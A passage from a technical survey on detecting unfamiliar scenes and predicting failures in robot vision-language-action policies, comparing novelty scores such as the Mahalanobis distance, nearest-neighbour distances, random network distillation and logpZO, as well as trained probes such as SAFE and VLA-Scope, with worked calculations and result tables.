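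Zhu and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic fairly well. They trained a classifier on averaged tokens, using examples of the same kinds of shift in other tasks. It flagged every scene with a moved camera but only 61% of those with a changed layout, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the unshifted scenes. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because lighting changes affect most of the image and the classifier caught only 72.5% of them. Perhaps the encoders' original training had made them insensitive to lighting, or the changes were mild.

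Some methods limit the dilution. Podolinsky and colleagues average each camera's tokens separately, so if something covers the wrist camera, its tokens don't mix with the unchanged ones from the other camera. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor counts an internal feature as active if it appears at any token, so one patch can be enough. Seligmann and colleagues score each token and keep the largest distance. Checking tokens individually creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If each of 256 tokens independently had a 0.1% chance of looking unusual in an ordinary image, 23% of ordinary images would contain at least one such token.

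*SAFE* tunes the pooling method, choosing among the first vector, the last, the mean, and the first and last joined together according to which best predicted failure in held-out rollouts of familiar tasks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested pooling on action tokens using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation through a small number of features and then rebuild it. The policies then acted on the rebuilt activations. One model's average success over four suites was 89.9% with its original activations, 81.3% when the autoencoder handled each token separately, and 3.3% when it worked from the mean. For another policy, SmolVLA, the choice between separate tokens and the mean made less than one percentage point of difference. Averaging can therefore remove information that some policies need to act, although a detector may need less.

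### Which layer works best?

Research on image recognition offers some guidance. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers across seven kinds of vision model, with ImageNet as the familiar data and four other image collections as the unfamiliar data. The last layer was usually the best single layer, but adding the scores of a few earlier layers improved detection further. For one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the paper's method cut the false-positive rate from 42% to 31% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

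The best combination differed between datasets, and the gains were less reliable for DINOv2 and a successor to SigLIP. OpenVLA's encoders come from these two families. The comparison may have favoured the last layer, because Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed every layer's features through a component trained for the last one. Their scores also rely on a list of object classes, which a VLA doesn't have.

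Park and colleagues made the most systematic comparison for VLAs, testing all 32 layers of OpenVLA as input to a failure predictor. Layers 20 to 31 did slightly better than the rest, but the good layers were within about 3% of one another in balanced accuracy, and an average over layers did as well as the best one. In Mahato and Ren's tests, layer 10 did clearly worse than layers 8 and 16, though this may be due more to their small sample than to the layers. Park and colleagues' result suggests that the exact layer matters little for predicting OpenVLA's failures. The choice may matter more for detecting unfamiliar scenes, because a visual change such as new wallpaper may be easier to detect in early layers than in those near the action output.

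*Look Before Acting* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It masked the image tokens for task-relevant parts of the scene at different depths and measured how much the predicted action changed. Masking them in early layers changed the action substantially, but masking them in the deepest layers changed it only slightly, probably because the policy had already moved most of the information it needed into other tokens. A detector that averages image tokens from a late layer may still pick up a strange scene, but the vectors it uses no longer have much influence on the robot.

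The size of a change in the activations is also a poor guide to its importance. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with reconstructions that captured 99.9% of their variance, and the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. They think tiny errors pushed movements into the wrong bins and compounded from step to step. π0.5 still succeeded more than 95% of the time at every layer they tested. For OpenVLA at least, a detector that keeps only the directions in which activations vary most could discard differences that decide whether the robot succeeds.

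Researchers still choose layers largely by guesswork. Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse their choice systematically. *SAFE* uses only the last layer and leaves combining several layers to future work.

### Does robot training remove visual detail?

A detector cannot use visual detail that has disappeared from the activations. *FiberTune* (2026) explains how training on actions could remove that detail. Suppose two images differ only in the tablecloth and call for the same action. The training loss rewards the right action but does not push the network to represent the two images differently. The difference may still survive, because the vision-language model learned to represent many such details before it was trained on robot data.

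Several experiments suggest that some of this structure is lost. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with two vision-language models, including Prismatic, on which OpenVLA is built. Each model received photographs of cups, bottles and knives, along with a question asking whether it saw the object. In plots of the middle-layer activations for the object's name, the objects formed separate clusters in the vision-language models but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. However, two-dimensional plots can mislead, and OpenVLA's robot training contained no such questions, so the unfamiliar prompt may explain part of the overlap.

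*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) tested the vision encoders of OpenVLA and π0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary fine-tuning separated the classes less well than a method designed to protect pretrained features, and a linear probe also did worse. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) followed π0 through fine-tuning and found that training on actions alone gradually eroded the task-based organisation the model had inherited. The quality of the remaining organisation correlated with success on unfamiliar inputs and in individual rollouts.

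*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from experiments with a UR5 robot arm. OpenVLA reached perfect accuracy on its fine-tuning data, but its predictions depended only weakly on the image. Noise changed the predictions more when it also shifted the overall brightness, which suggests that brightness mattered more than the objects. The fine-tuning included no validation step that might have exposed overfitting, so the result may reflect that training procedure more than VLAs in general.

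*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It examined value vectors, which are fixed weights that a layer adds to its activations in varying amounts, and found that recognisable patterns, many of them to do with meaning, were about as common after robot training as before. The concepts evidently remain in the weights, but a particular mug on the table may no longer activate them.

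Zhu and colleagues' detector bears more directly on the question because it worked with an OpenVLA model already fine-tuned on LIBERO. It flagged every moved camera and 91% of new backgrounds, although the tasks gave the model little reason to represent backgrounds. Fine-tuning had therefore not removed these coarse differences from the embeddings the detector used. It also flagged 61% of changed layouts, but this result is harder to interpret because the finer detail may have been lost or the averaging may have hidden it. Running the same detector on the same scenes before and after robot training, with and without averaging, could distinguish these explanations.

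## How can novelty be scored from training data alone?

A monitor has to turn each vector of activations into a single novelty score. The simplest method needs only the demonstrations the policy was trained on. An engineer runs the trained policy over the recorded images, saves the activations for each frame, and describes the region these vectors occupy. The score measures how far a new vector lies from that region. The engineer doesn't have to collect failures, which can damage a real robot, or guess which shifts the robot will meet.

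The robot studies that tested such scores mostly counted failed rollouts as the positive cases, so their results don't directly show how well the scores detect unfamiliar scenes.

### Distance in units of ordinary variation

The obvious score is the straight-line distance from the average training activation. But activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a large step in a variable direction may be quite ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. If μ is the mean of the training activations and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, a new activation x has the distance

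d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Multiplying by the inverse of C has the effect of measuring each direction in its own standard deviations.

Suppose an activation has only two uncorrelated numbers, with means of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) lies 3 units from the mean, and its Mahalanobis distance is √(9/4) = 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is closer to the mean, at 1.5 units, but has a larger Mahalanobis distance of √(2.25/0.25) = 3. If the data follow a bell curve, about 13% of training frames have a first number at least 3 units from the mean, while only about 0.3% have a second number at least 1.5 units from the mean.

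The covariance matrix also accounts for correlation. Suppose two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second point is farther because the two numbers nearly always rise and fall together in the training data. A monitor that checked each number separately would miss this, since both values are ordinary on their own.

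Under a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve), the log probability density at x is −½ d(x)² plus a constant, where d(x) is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean. Ranking activations by this distance is therefore the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a single Gaussian fitted to the training data.

### Estimating a covariance in a thousand dimensions

Real activation vectors are much longer. Seligmann and colleagues use vectors of 1,024 numbers in VLA-FAIL, so their covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. A matrix for OpenVLA's 4,096-number vectors would have about 8.4 million. With only 500 training frames, the vectors vary around their mean in at most 499 independent directions. In a 1,024-dimensional space, the estimated variance in the remaining 525 directions is zero, so the matrix has no inverse.

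Collecting more frames removes the zeros but leaves a subtler error. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many independent frames as dimensions. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix then gives the direction with the smallest estimate nearly 12 times its correct weight, purely by chance. Robot data make this worse, because a hundred demonstrations may contain tens of thousands of frames but far fewer independent ones.

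The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a small constant λ to the variance in every direction before the inversion. In the formula, C + λI replaces C, where I is the identity matrix, and a direction with estimated variance v gets the weight 1/(v + λ). Too large a λ can undo the correction that the Mahalanobis distance was supposed to make. In the first two-number example, setting λ to 1 changes the squared distances to 9/5 and 2.25/1.25, which are both 1.8, so the two points tie. Any larger λ puts the points back in their straight-line order.

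A very small λ has the opposite drawback. Seligmann and colleagues use 10⁻⁶ only to make the inversion possible, and they say it needs no tuning. In a direction where the training data did not vary, this gives a weight of one million, so a deviation of 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance. That increase is modest, since an ordinary Gaussian vector with 1,024 numbers already has a squared distance of about 1,024. But such increases leave the raw score with no natural cut-off, so engineers have to set the threshold from scores on ordinary rollouts.

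### Distance to stored examples

A nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that the data have any particular shape. It keeps the training activations x₁, …, x_N and finds the one closest to the new activation, using either of two distances:

Euclidean: minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

Cosine: minᵢ [1 − (x · xᵢ) / (‖x‖ ‖xᵢ‖)]

Euclidean distance measures the gap between two vectors, while cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. If (3, 0) is the only stored vector, a new vector (6, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 3 and a cosine distance of 0. Cosine distance therefore helps when the length of an activation varies for reasons unrelated to the scene, but it discards useful information when length helps distinguish new scenes from familiar ones. If an engineer first scales all vectors to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two scores give the same ranking.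 Many implementations use the distance to the k-th nearest example so that a single odd frame in the demonstrations can't make a strange scene look familiar.

Storing 50,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers takes about 200 megabytes, and the monitor has to search them at every step. The most variable directions also dominate plain Euclidean distance, as in the first example.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a more compact method taken from earlier work on robot fleets. It first applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training vectors vary most and drops the others. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then summarises what remains by 64 cluster centres. With the retained directions as the columns of a matrix W and the centres written as cₖ, the score is

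minₖ ‖Wᵀ(x − μ) − cₖ‖.

The monitor now makes 64 comparisons per step instead of thousands, but it can no longer detect changes that occur only in the dropped directions. If it keeps just the more variable direction in the two-number example, the point (0, 1.5) lands on the mean and looks ordinary, although its Mahalanobis distance is 3. Directions with little variance can matter a great deal, as Jin and colleagues found when OpenVLA failed on near-perfect reconstructions of its activations.

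### Networks fitted only to familiar data

Random network distillation replaces the explicit distance with a prediction error. It uses two networks. The target network f_T gets random weights, which stay fixed. The predictor network f_θ learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training data. The score for a new input is the remaining gap:

s(x) = ‖f_T(x) − f_θ(x)‖².

The target's outputs have no meaning and only give the predictor something arbitrary to learn. The gap between the two networks' outputs tends to be small near the training data and larger elsewhere, where the predictor was not trained to match the target. However, a predictor that generalised well enough would also match the target on strange inputs, and the score would miss them. Scoring novelty by a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error relies on a similar assumption, that the error is larger away from the training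 data.

The score that Xu and colleagues propose, logpZO, uses flow matching, the technique with which π0.5's action expert turns noise into movements. Here the network learns to go the other way, from an observation to noise. During training, software pairs an observation vector O with a random Gaussian vector Z and picks a point on the straight line between them,

O[s] = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1.

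The network f_θ learns to predict the direction of travel, Z − O, from that point and s. At test time, the monitor starts from a new observation and follows the predicted directions to s = 1, reaching a noise vector Z_O. This vector should resemble typical Gaussian noise if the observation is familiar, but may lie further from the origin if it is unfamiliar. The score is the squared length ‖Z_O‖². Since the Gaussian log-density of Z_O is −½‖Z_O‖² plus a constant, a higher score means a less probable noise vector.

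The density of the observation itself would require another term, for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way. That term is hard to estimate when vectors are long, so Xu and colleagues leave it out. They also take the whole journey in one step:

Z_O = O + f_θ(O, 0).

This shortcut changes what the score measures. At s = 0, the network receives O but no information about the noise vector paired with it. If the pairing was random, as in ordinary flow matching, the best guess for Z is its average, which is zero, so the best output is −O. A perfectly trained network would thus give Z_O = 0 for every familiar observation, whereas following the full flow would give a typical Gaussian vector. One-step logpZO therefore resembles random network distillation, because it measures a network's error on a simple target learned only from familiar data. It can still be a good novelty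 score, but it is only loosely a measure of density.

### FAIL-Detect: a trial on smaller policies

Xu and colleagues, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, built logpZO for a failure detector called FAIL-Detect. The detector first reduces each moment to one number, using a score trained only on successful demonstrations. It then flags the moment if that number exceeds a threshold that changes over the course of the rollout. Engineers can swap one score for another, so the study could compare nine of them.

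The policies were much smaller than VLAs. Each was a diffusion or flow-matching policy trained for a single task, with no large language model. The scores used a vector that combined the robot's state, such as its gripper position, with image features from an encoder trained along with the policy. This vector had 274 numbers in most of the simulated tasks and up to 6,732 on the real robot.

Besides logpZO, random network distillation and the method with 64 cluster centres, the comparison included the full density of the observation, two networks that estimate their own uncertainty, a measure of how much the flow's path curves, and the smoothness of the planned motion. It also included STAC, which sampled 256 action plans per step and checked whether they agreed with the previous batch. The version of random network distillation used here also received the planned actions, so its score was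 not purely visual.

In simulation, the robots had to put a nut on a peg, move a can, pass a hammer between two arms and assemble a hanging frame. The camera moved up 10 centimetres partway through a rollout, to imitate someone bumping into it. The flow-matching policy's success rate fell from 85% to 63% at passing the hammer and from 98% to 84% at moving the can. The target in every test was failure, under both normal and shifted conditions.

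The four tasks, two conditions and two measures of accuracy gave 16 comparisons for this policy. Xu and colleagues say in one place in their paper that logpZO did best in nine of them, and in another that it did best in ten. STAC was best in four, random network distillation in two, and the 64 cluster centres in none. On a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill, logpZO did best in seven of 12 comparisons, though each of those tests had only 20 or 50 rollouts. On one simulated task, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step, against 1.45 seconds for STAC.

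Accuracy was modest. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages use the best score in each case, chosen after the results were known, so someone who had to commit to one score beforehand would do somewhat worse.

Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes followed simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, more than the image features. This is the most important limitation for detecting unfamiliar scenes. A gripper that closes on nothing is a useful sign of failure, so a score that responds to it may predict failures fairly well and still miss a changed scene.

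### VLA-FAIL's last-layer distance

Seligmann and colleagues applied the older and simpler Mahalanobis distance to full-sized VLAs. They tested π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller policy with 0.9 billion parameters, on six real tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task for fine-tuning. Their detector, VLA-FAIL, combines the distance with a check of whether successive action plans agree, but the distance also works alone.

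The action expert starts from random noise, so its activations vary between runs on the same image. Seligmann and colleagues therefore draw one noise sample and reuse it for every image, both in the training data and during rollouts. They read the activations at the start of refinement, when the expert's input is still pure noise and any sample suits every scene equally well. Later in refinement, the input is a partly refined action that depends on the scene, so a fixed value that suited one image would not suit another.

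On the real tasks, the chunk has 20 actions for π0.5 and 30 for X-VLA, with one activation vector for each. Write fₛ(o) for the vector at position s, given observation o and the fixed noise. After fine-tuning, one pass over the N training observations yields a separate mean and covariance for each position:

μₛ = (1/N) Σᵢ fₛ(oᵢ)

Cₛ = (1/N) Σᵢ (fₛ(oᵢ) − μₛ)(fₛ(oᵢ) − μₛ)ᵀ

During a rollout, the monitor computes the squared, regularized distance at each position and keeps the largest:

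score(o) = maxₛ (fₛ(o) − μₛ)ᵀ (Cₛ + λI)⁻¹ (fₛ(o) − μₛ).

With the maximum, a single strange position can raise the score even if the other 19 look normal. Seligmann and colleagues found no need to smooth the score over time.

Pooling all positions into one mean and one covariance, instead of keeping separate statistics for each, made detection worse. X-VLA's area under the penalized detection time curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.19 to 0.24 on a task that involved putting red cubes in a drawer, and from 0.20 to 0.42 on a longer task in a toy kitchen. Seligmann and colleagues list a worse result from pooling in all 12 combinations of task and policy, though one of the 12 rows, for π0.5 stacking cups, doesn't match the scores they give for the same detector elsewhere.

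Predicting an action far ahead may call for different features from predicting the next one. This would be consistent with the effect of pooling covariance across positions. The pooled covariance equals the average covariance within positions plus the covariance of their means. If the means differ, pooling inflates the variance along the directions in which they differ, so real deviations in those directions count for less in the novelty score.

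Seligmann and colleagues also kept the features and replaced the distance with random network distillation or logpZO. The table shows averages over the six real tasks, with failure as the target. Most of the figures for the two alternatives come from a single run.

| Score | X-VLA, precision-recall area | X-VLA, penalized detection time area | π0.5, precision-recall area | π0.5, penalized detection time area | Preprocessing, minutes |
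|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 70 |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 153 |
| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 183 |

Neither alternative improved the average detection-time area for either policy, and both needed more than twice as much preprocessing time as the Mahalanobis distance on the same graphics card. Nearly all of the Mahalanobis distance's preprocessing time was spent running the policy over the training images, and computing the means and covariances took only three minutes. However, logpZO had a slightly better precision-recall area for π0.5, and results varied widely between tasks. With X-VLA, logpZO's detection-time area was 0.24 on the cup task, against 0.33 for the Mahalanobis distance, but 0.20 against 0.08 on a task of stacking two T-shaped objects. Shorter preprocessing and ease of use are as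 much a reason to choose the Mahalanobis distance as its accuracy.

How the monitor reads the features seems to matter more than which distance it uses. When random network distillation used features from random noise samples and from every refinement step of π0.5, its detection-time area worsened from 0.35 to 0.51. But fixing the noise doesn't remove its influence altogether, because the scores still depend on which sample was drawn. Seligmann and colleagues repeated each evaluation with three samples on the same rollouts. For π0.5 in the toy kitchen, the 95% confidence interval for the distance's detection-time area ran from 0.20 to 0.46. An engineer could try several samples on held-out rollouts, or average the scores from a few, which would take more computation.

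### When the distance misleads

A novelty score doesn't measure whether a change matters to the task. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, gives more weight to directions in the activations that vary less in the training data. If every demonstration used the same tablecloth, any direction that reflects the cloth has almost no variance and gets an enormous weight, so a new cloth could produce a huge score even if the robot works well on it. Using features close to the action output should reduce the problem but may not remove it, because, as Seligmann and colleagues point out, last-layer features still contain variation that the final step discards when it computes the action.

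Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) show in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* that novelty detectors can raise alarms even when the policy succeeds. They trained a diffusion policy to close a box with two mobile robots, then changed the box's size and proportions beyond anything in the demonstrations. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these rollouts. Three detectors compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful rollouts, using features from the policy's own encoder or from one of two general image models. All three raised an alarm in every rollout with a changed box. With familiar boxes, they gave false alarms in only 2 to 5% of successful rollouts.

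These three detected unfamiliar scenes almost perfectly, but as failure predictors they could not tell one changed box from another. They summed their scores over the rollout, which probably contributed, since a small excess at every step would eventually cross the threshold. The same kind of detector did well on another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, where, according to Agia and colleagues, unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure. It is hard to count on the same coincidence in a new task.

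Xu and colleagues met the same difficulty on their real robot. When the towel was crumpled or had a new colour, most scores lost accuracy if their thresholds came from ordinary conditions, and at times almost every successful rollout triggered an alarm. They suspect that slow or jerky motion, which was common in the successful rollouts, caused some of these alarms. Even if they are right, the policy could still do the task. With a green towel instead of the usual white or grey one, for example, the flow-matching policy cleaned up the spill in 76% of 50 attempts.

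Training data that cover several tasks cause the opposite error, in which a strange activation looks normal. Suppose activations along one direction cluster around −5 for one task and +5 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A single Gaussian fitted to both has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. An activation at 0 is five standard deviations from either task's mean, yet its Mahalanobis distance is zero, the lowest possible novelty score. The same inflated variance hurt the pooled token positions, and it could be far worse for a policy fine-tuned on dozens of tasks. Scoring by distance to the nearest neighbours or cluster centres would flag activations in the gap between the groups. So would fitting a separate Gaussian for each task and selecting it by the instruction, but each covariance would then be estimated from fewer frames. None of these methods helps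 with a task missing from the training data, whose frames may all look novel even if the policy can do the task.

The training data may also be unavailable, since a developer can release a policy's weights without its demonstrations, or too large to process. VLA-FAIL's pass over 100 demonstrations took about an hour on one graphics card. At that rate, OpenVLA's 970,000 pretraining demonstrations would take more than a year, although a random sample of frames would probably be enough. Another option is to collect successful rollouts with the finished policy and use those as the reference, as Agia and colleagues did with 50 rollouts per simulated task and ten on a real robot. The score then measures departure from what the policy normally encounters when it succeeds, rather than from its training data. Ten rollouts are also far too few to estimate a covariance reliably in 1,024 dimensions.

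The reference mean and covariance need updating whenever the policy learns something new. Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, had a person briefly take control whenever a robot was heading for trouble, then retrained the policy on those corrections. With a camera on the arm, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and 20 corrections put a pen in a box in all ten trials, while one trained on 40 ordinary demonstrations succeeded in six of ten. The corrections added previously unfamiliar states to the training set, so a mean and covariance computed before the retraining would give false alarms. Moletta and colleagues also studied the Mahalanobis distance as a cue for when to step in, but in their system the operator makes that decision.

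Finally, a policy can fail even when its observations resemble the training data. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. When policies in LIBERO-Plus ignored a new instruction and went for their usual target, every image along the way could have come from a good demonstration. Stopping can be just as hard to detect. Seligmann and colleagues trained their policies to return to a resting position after each task and stay there, so an arm at rest looks normal. Only the objects on the table show whether the robot finished the task or stopped early, and that difference may barely change the distance from the training data.

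## What does a detector gain from examples of shifted scenes and failures?

A novelty score uses only ordinary data, so it can't distinguish a harmless departure from a damaging one. Engineers can also train a detector on labelled examples of what it should catch. Shifted scenes are easy to label, at least in simulation, because whoever moves the camera already knows the label and the robot doesn't have to act. Failed rollouts take more work to collect, because the policy has to attempt the task and sometimes fail.

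A probe trained on shifted scenes learns how those particular shifts change the activations, whether or not they do any harm. If it is trained on failed rollouts instead, it learns which activations accompany this policy's failures, including failures in ordinary scenes.

### A classifier trained on shifted scenes

Zhu and colleagues used shift labels to train the scene detector in VLA-Scope. They took an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO's ten Spatial tasks and collected 50 ordinary starting scenes per task, plus 20 for each of the seven kinds of shift in LIBERO-Plus. That gave 500 familiar inputs and 1,400 shifted ones. For each input, the averaged image and text tokens form one joined vector z. A logistic regression then computes

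d(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b))),

and flags the scene if d(z) is above 0.5. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that the score is high for shifted scenes and low for familiar ones.

Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier on nine tasks, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every task had served as the test. The ROC-AUC for unfamiliar scenes was 0.945. At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier caught 84.6% of the shifted scenes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the familiar ones. The detection rate was 100% for moved cameras, 93.5% for changed starting positions of the arm, 89% for sensor noise, 85% for rewritten instructions and 61% for layout changes. The detector added about 2 milliseconds to the 179 that OpenVLA needed to generate an action.

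About 97% of the detector's flags were correct, but nearly three quarters of the test scenes were shifted. If only one scene in 20 were shifted, about 42% of its flags would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

The low figure for layout may come from the training labels as well as from averaging the image tokens. LIBERO's Spatial tasks place the same objects in different positions. The classifier was trained with nine of these arrangements labelled as familiar, which may have made it less sensitive to object positions.

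For comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested a novelty score that used only familiar scenes. The score was the cosine distance from each input to the nearest of 450 familiar vectors from the other nine tasks, and its ROC-AUC was 0.818, which was 0.13 below the classifier's. Seeing examples of the shifts surely helped the classifier, but other differences may have contributed to the gap. Zhu and colleagues reduced the influence of the text features on the classifier but not on the distance. Ordinary scenes from the test task were also somewhat new to both methods, and only the classifier could learn from its labels which differences between tasks to ignore. Because the comparison included only one novelty score, the gap is a poor guide to how much shift labels help in general.

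### What the instruction adds

The text half of the vector helps only with rewritten instructions. A classifier using only the image tokens had a ROC-AUC of 0.883 and caught 75.0% of the shifted inputs, with the same false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Adding the text raised the number of rewritten instructions caught from 18 to 170 out of 200. Across the other six kinds of shift, the image-only version caught 86.0% and the combined version 84.5%. For layout changes alone, adding the text lowered the count from 133 to 122 out of 200. An engineer who cares only about visual changes could therefore leave out the instruction without lowering the detection rate at this threshold.

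A text-only version apparently scored every rewritten instruction higher than every original one, even though the test task was missing from the training data. Its ROC-AUC averaged just 0.571 over seven kinds of shift because the other six don't change the instruction. Within a task, the classifier must give an ordinary scene and a scene with a moved camera the same score, so its ROC-AUC on each of those six is 0.5. The average can only reach 0.571 if the ROC-AUC on rewritten instructions is 1.0, because (6 × 0.5 + 1.0) / 7 = 0.571.

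The classifier probably hadn't learned to recognise unfamiliar requests in general. The machine-written instructions may share a style that it picked up from the other nine tasks. If so, it might not flag an unusual request that a person made in a few plain words.

### Shifts that nobody listed

Image classifiers can likewise learn patterns specific to how the shifts were produced. Zhu and colleagues held out some tasks for testing, but they included every kind of shift in training. The classifier had already trained on 180 other moved cameras when it was tested on the 20 in a test task. Its perfect score on cameras is therefore no evidence that it would detect a kind of shift missing from the training set.

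A detector trained on examples of shifted scenes could miss a new kind of shift. Suppose, for example, that the activations consist of two numbers, and every shift in the training set raises the first but does not change the second. Logistic regression would put nearly all its weight on the first number, so a new kind of shift that changed only the second would hardly affect the score, however large the change. A Mahalanobis distance would detect this shift if the second number varied little in ordinary scenes.

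One could test this directly on Zhu and colleagues' data by training the classifier on six kinds of shift, testing it on the seventh, and repeating this for each kind. Accuracy might drop substantially on the kind left out of training. Mahato and Ren's occlusion-trained monitor did much worse on camera jitter, though it was meant to detect imminent failure, not unfamiliar scenes. Until someone runs this test, it would be sensible to use a novelty score alongside the classifier. The nearest-neighbour score was less accurate on the listed shifts, but it didn't require examples of them beforehand.

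### SAFE learns from outcomes

A detector trained on failure labels predicts failure, so from here on the positive cases are failed rollouts. The plots described earlier motivated the failure predictor in *SAFE*. In them, π0-FAST's activations moved into a common region, the "failure zone", after a rollout went wrong. The plots were made with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together without using the outcomes, so the labels could not have produced the grouping. Where failures in different tasks produce similar activations, a probe trained on some tasks should also work on others.

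*SAFE* describes two versions of the predictor. Both learn only from the final outcome, and they treat every step of a failed rollout as a positive example, even the steps before anything went wrong. SAFE-MLP passes the activation e_t at each step through a two-layer network g, squeezes the output to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function σ, and keeps a running total:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

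The training loss adds up t − s_t over the steps of a failed rollout and s_t over the steps of a successful one. For a failed rollout of T steps, the sum can be rearranged as

Σ_t (t − s_t) = Σ_t (T − t + 1) · [1 − σ(g(e_t))].

The first step has T times the weight of the last, because its output stays in the running total until the end. The loss therefore weights the early steps most heavily, when the policy has usually made no mistake yet.

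This may help explain why SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures in LIBERO after the first step. The robot can hardly have done anything wrong by then, so the probe must have responded to the task or the starting scene. Such a forecast can be useful, but it's different from detecting an error the robot has already made, such as dropping an object.

SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network that carries a memory of 256 numbers from one step to the next and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The memory can help because OpenVLA has none of its own, so a single activation may not show how long the robot has been stuck. A recurrent probe could learn to track repeated attempts.

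### SAFE on familiar and new tasks

In the LIBERO tests, the experimenters trained each predictor on seven of the ten Long tasks and held out the other three. They scored all rollouts of a task only up to the length of its shortest one, so that a detector couldn't score well just by counting steps. Another set of tests used SimplerEnv, a simulator modelled on two real robot set-ups, with three training tasks and one held-out task for each robot. On a real Franka arm, the experimenters recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three of the tasks.

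The table gives the ROC-AUC for failure, first on new rollouts of the training tasks and then on the held-out tasks.

| Policy and test | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Cosine distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.74 |
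| π0 (independent copy), SimplerEnv | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.53 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.54 |

In simulation, the trained networks had little advantage on familiar tasks, where SAFE-MLP and the cosine distance both averaged 0.81. On held-out tasks, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78 and the cosine distance 0.74, with most of the difference coming from SimplerEnv. The results also depended on the choice of held-out tasks. SAFE-MLP's score for π0 on held-out LIBERO tasks had a standard deviation of 0.12 over three random splits, several times larger than the differences between methods for the same model and tasks.

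Results on the real arm were less encouraging. SAFE-MLP fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on new tasks, though it still did best of any method there. *SAFE* suggests that the 13 real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. This fits the plots, in which the real arm's failures did not separate from its successes.

The distances in the table are not pure novelty scores, because they also use failed rollouts. Each is the distance to stored activations from successes minus the distance to those from failures:

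s_t = d(e_t, successes) − d(e_t, failures).

*SAFE* adapts random network distillation and logpZO in the same way, by training one model on successes and another on failures. The table therefore compares several ways of using failure examples but doesn't measure how much those examples add to a score built from successes alone.

A good policy also produces few failures for a detector to learn from. π0 succeeded in 85% of its LIBERO rollouts. The training set was 60% of the rollouts from seven tasks, which is 210 rollouts, so about 31 of them would have been failures. As policies improve, engineers will have to run more rollouts or make the tasks harder to collect the same number of failures.

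The LIBERO tests used the benchmark's standard starting states, but Zhu and colleagues retrained both versions on their 1,400 shifted rollouts, again holding out one task at a time. After 60 steps, the ROC-AUC for failure was 0.81 for SAFE-MLP and 0.74 for SAFE-LSTM. So failure labels can be useful when every scene is unfamiliar, though here too the probes had trained on the same kinds of shift.

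### Finding the failure within a rollout

If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it next to the bowl, SAFE's labels mark both the grasp and the drop as failures. Park and colleagues argue that this interferes with the detector's training, so they designed Hide-and-Seek to find the moments that indicate failure using only the final outcome as a label. It averages the activations over short windows of steps, and a recurrent network then gives each moment a score between 0 and 1. Two losses are used to train the network to produce these scores.

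One loss compares a failed rollout with a successful one, using only the highest score in each:

L_between = max(0, m − max_t s_t(failed) + max_t s_t(successful)).

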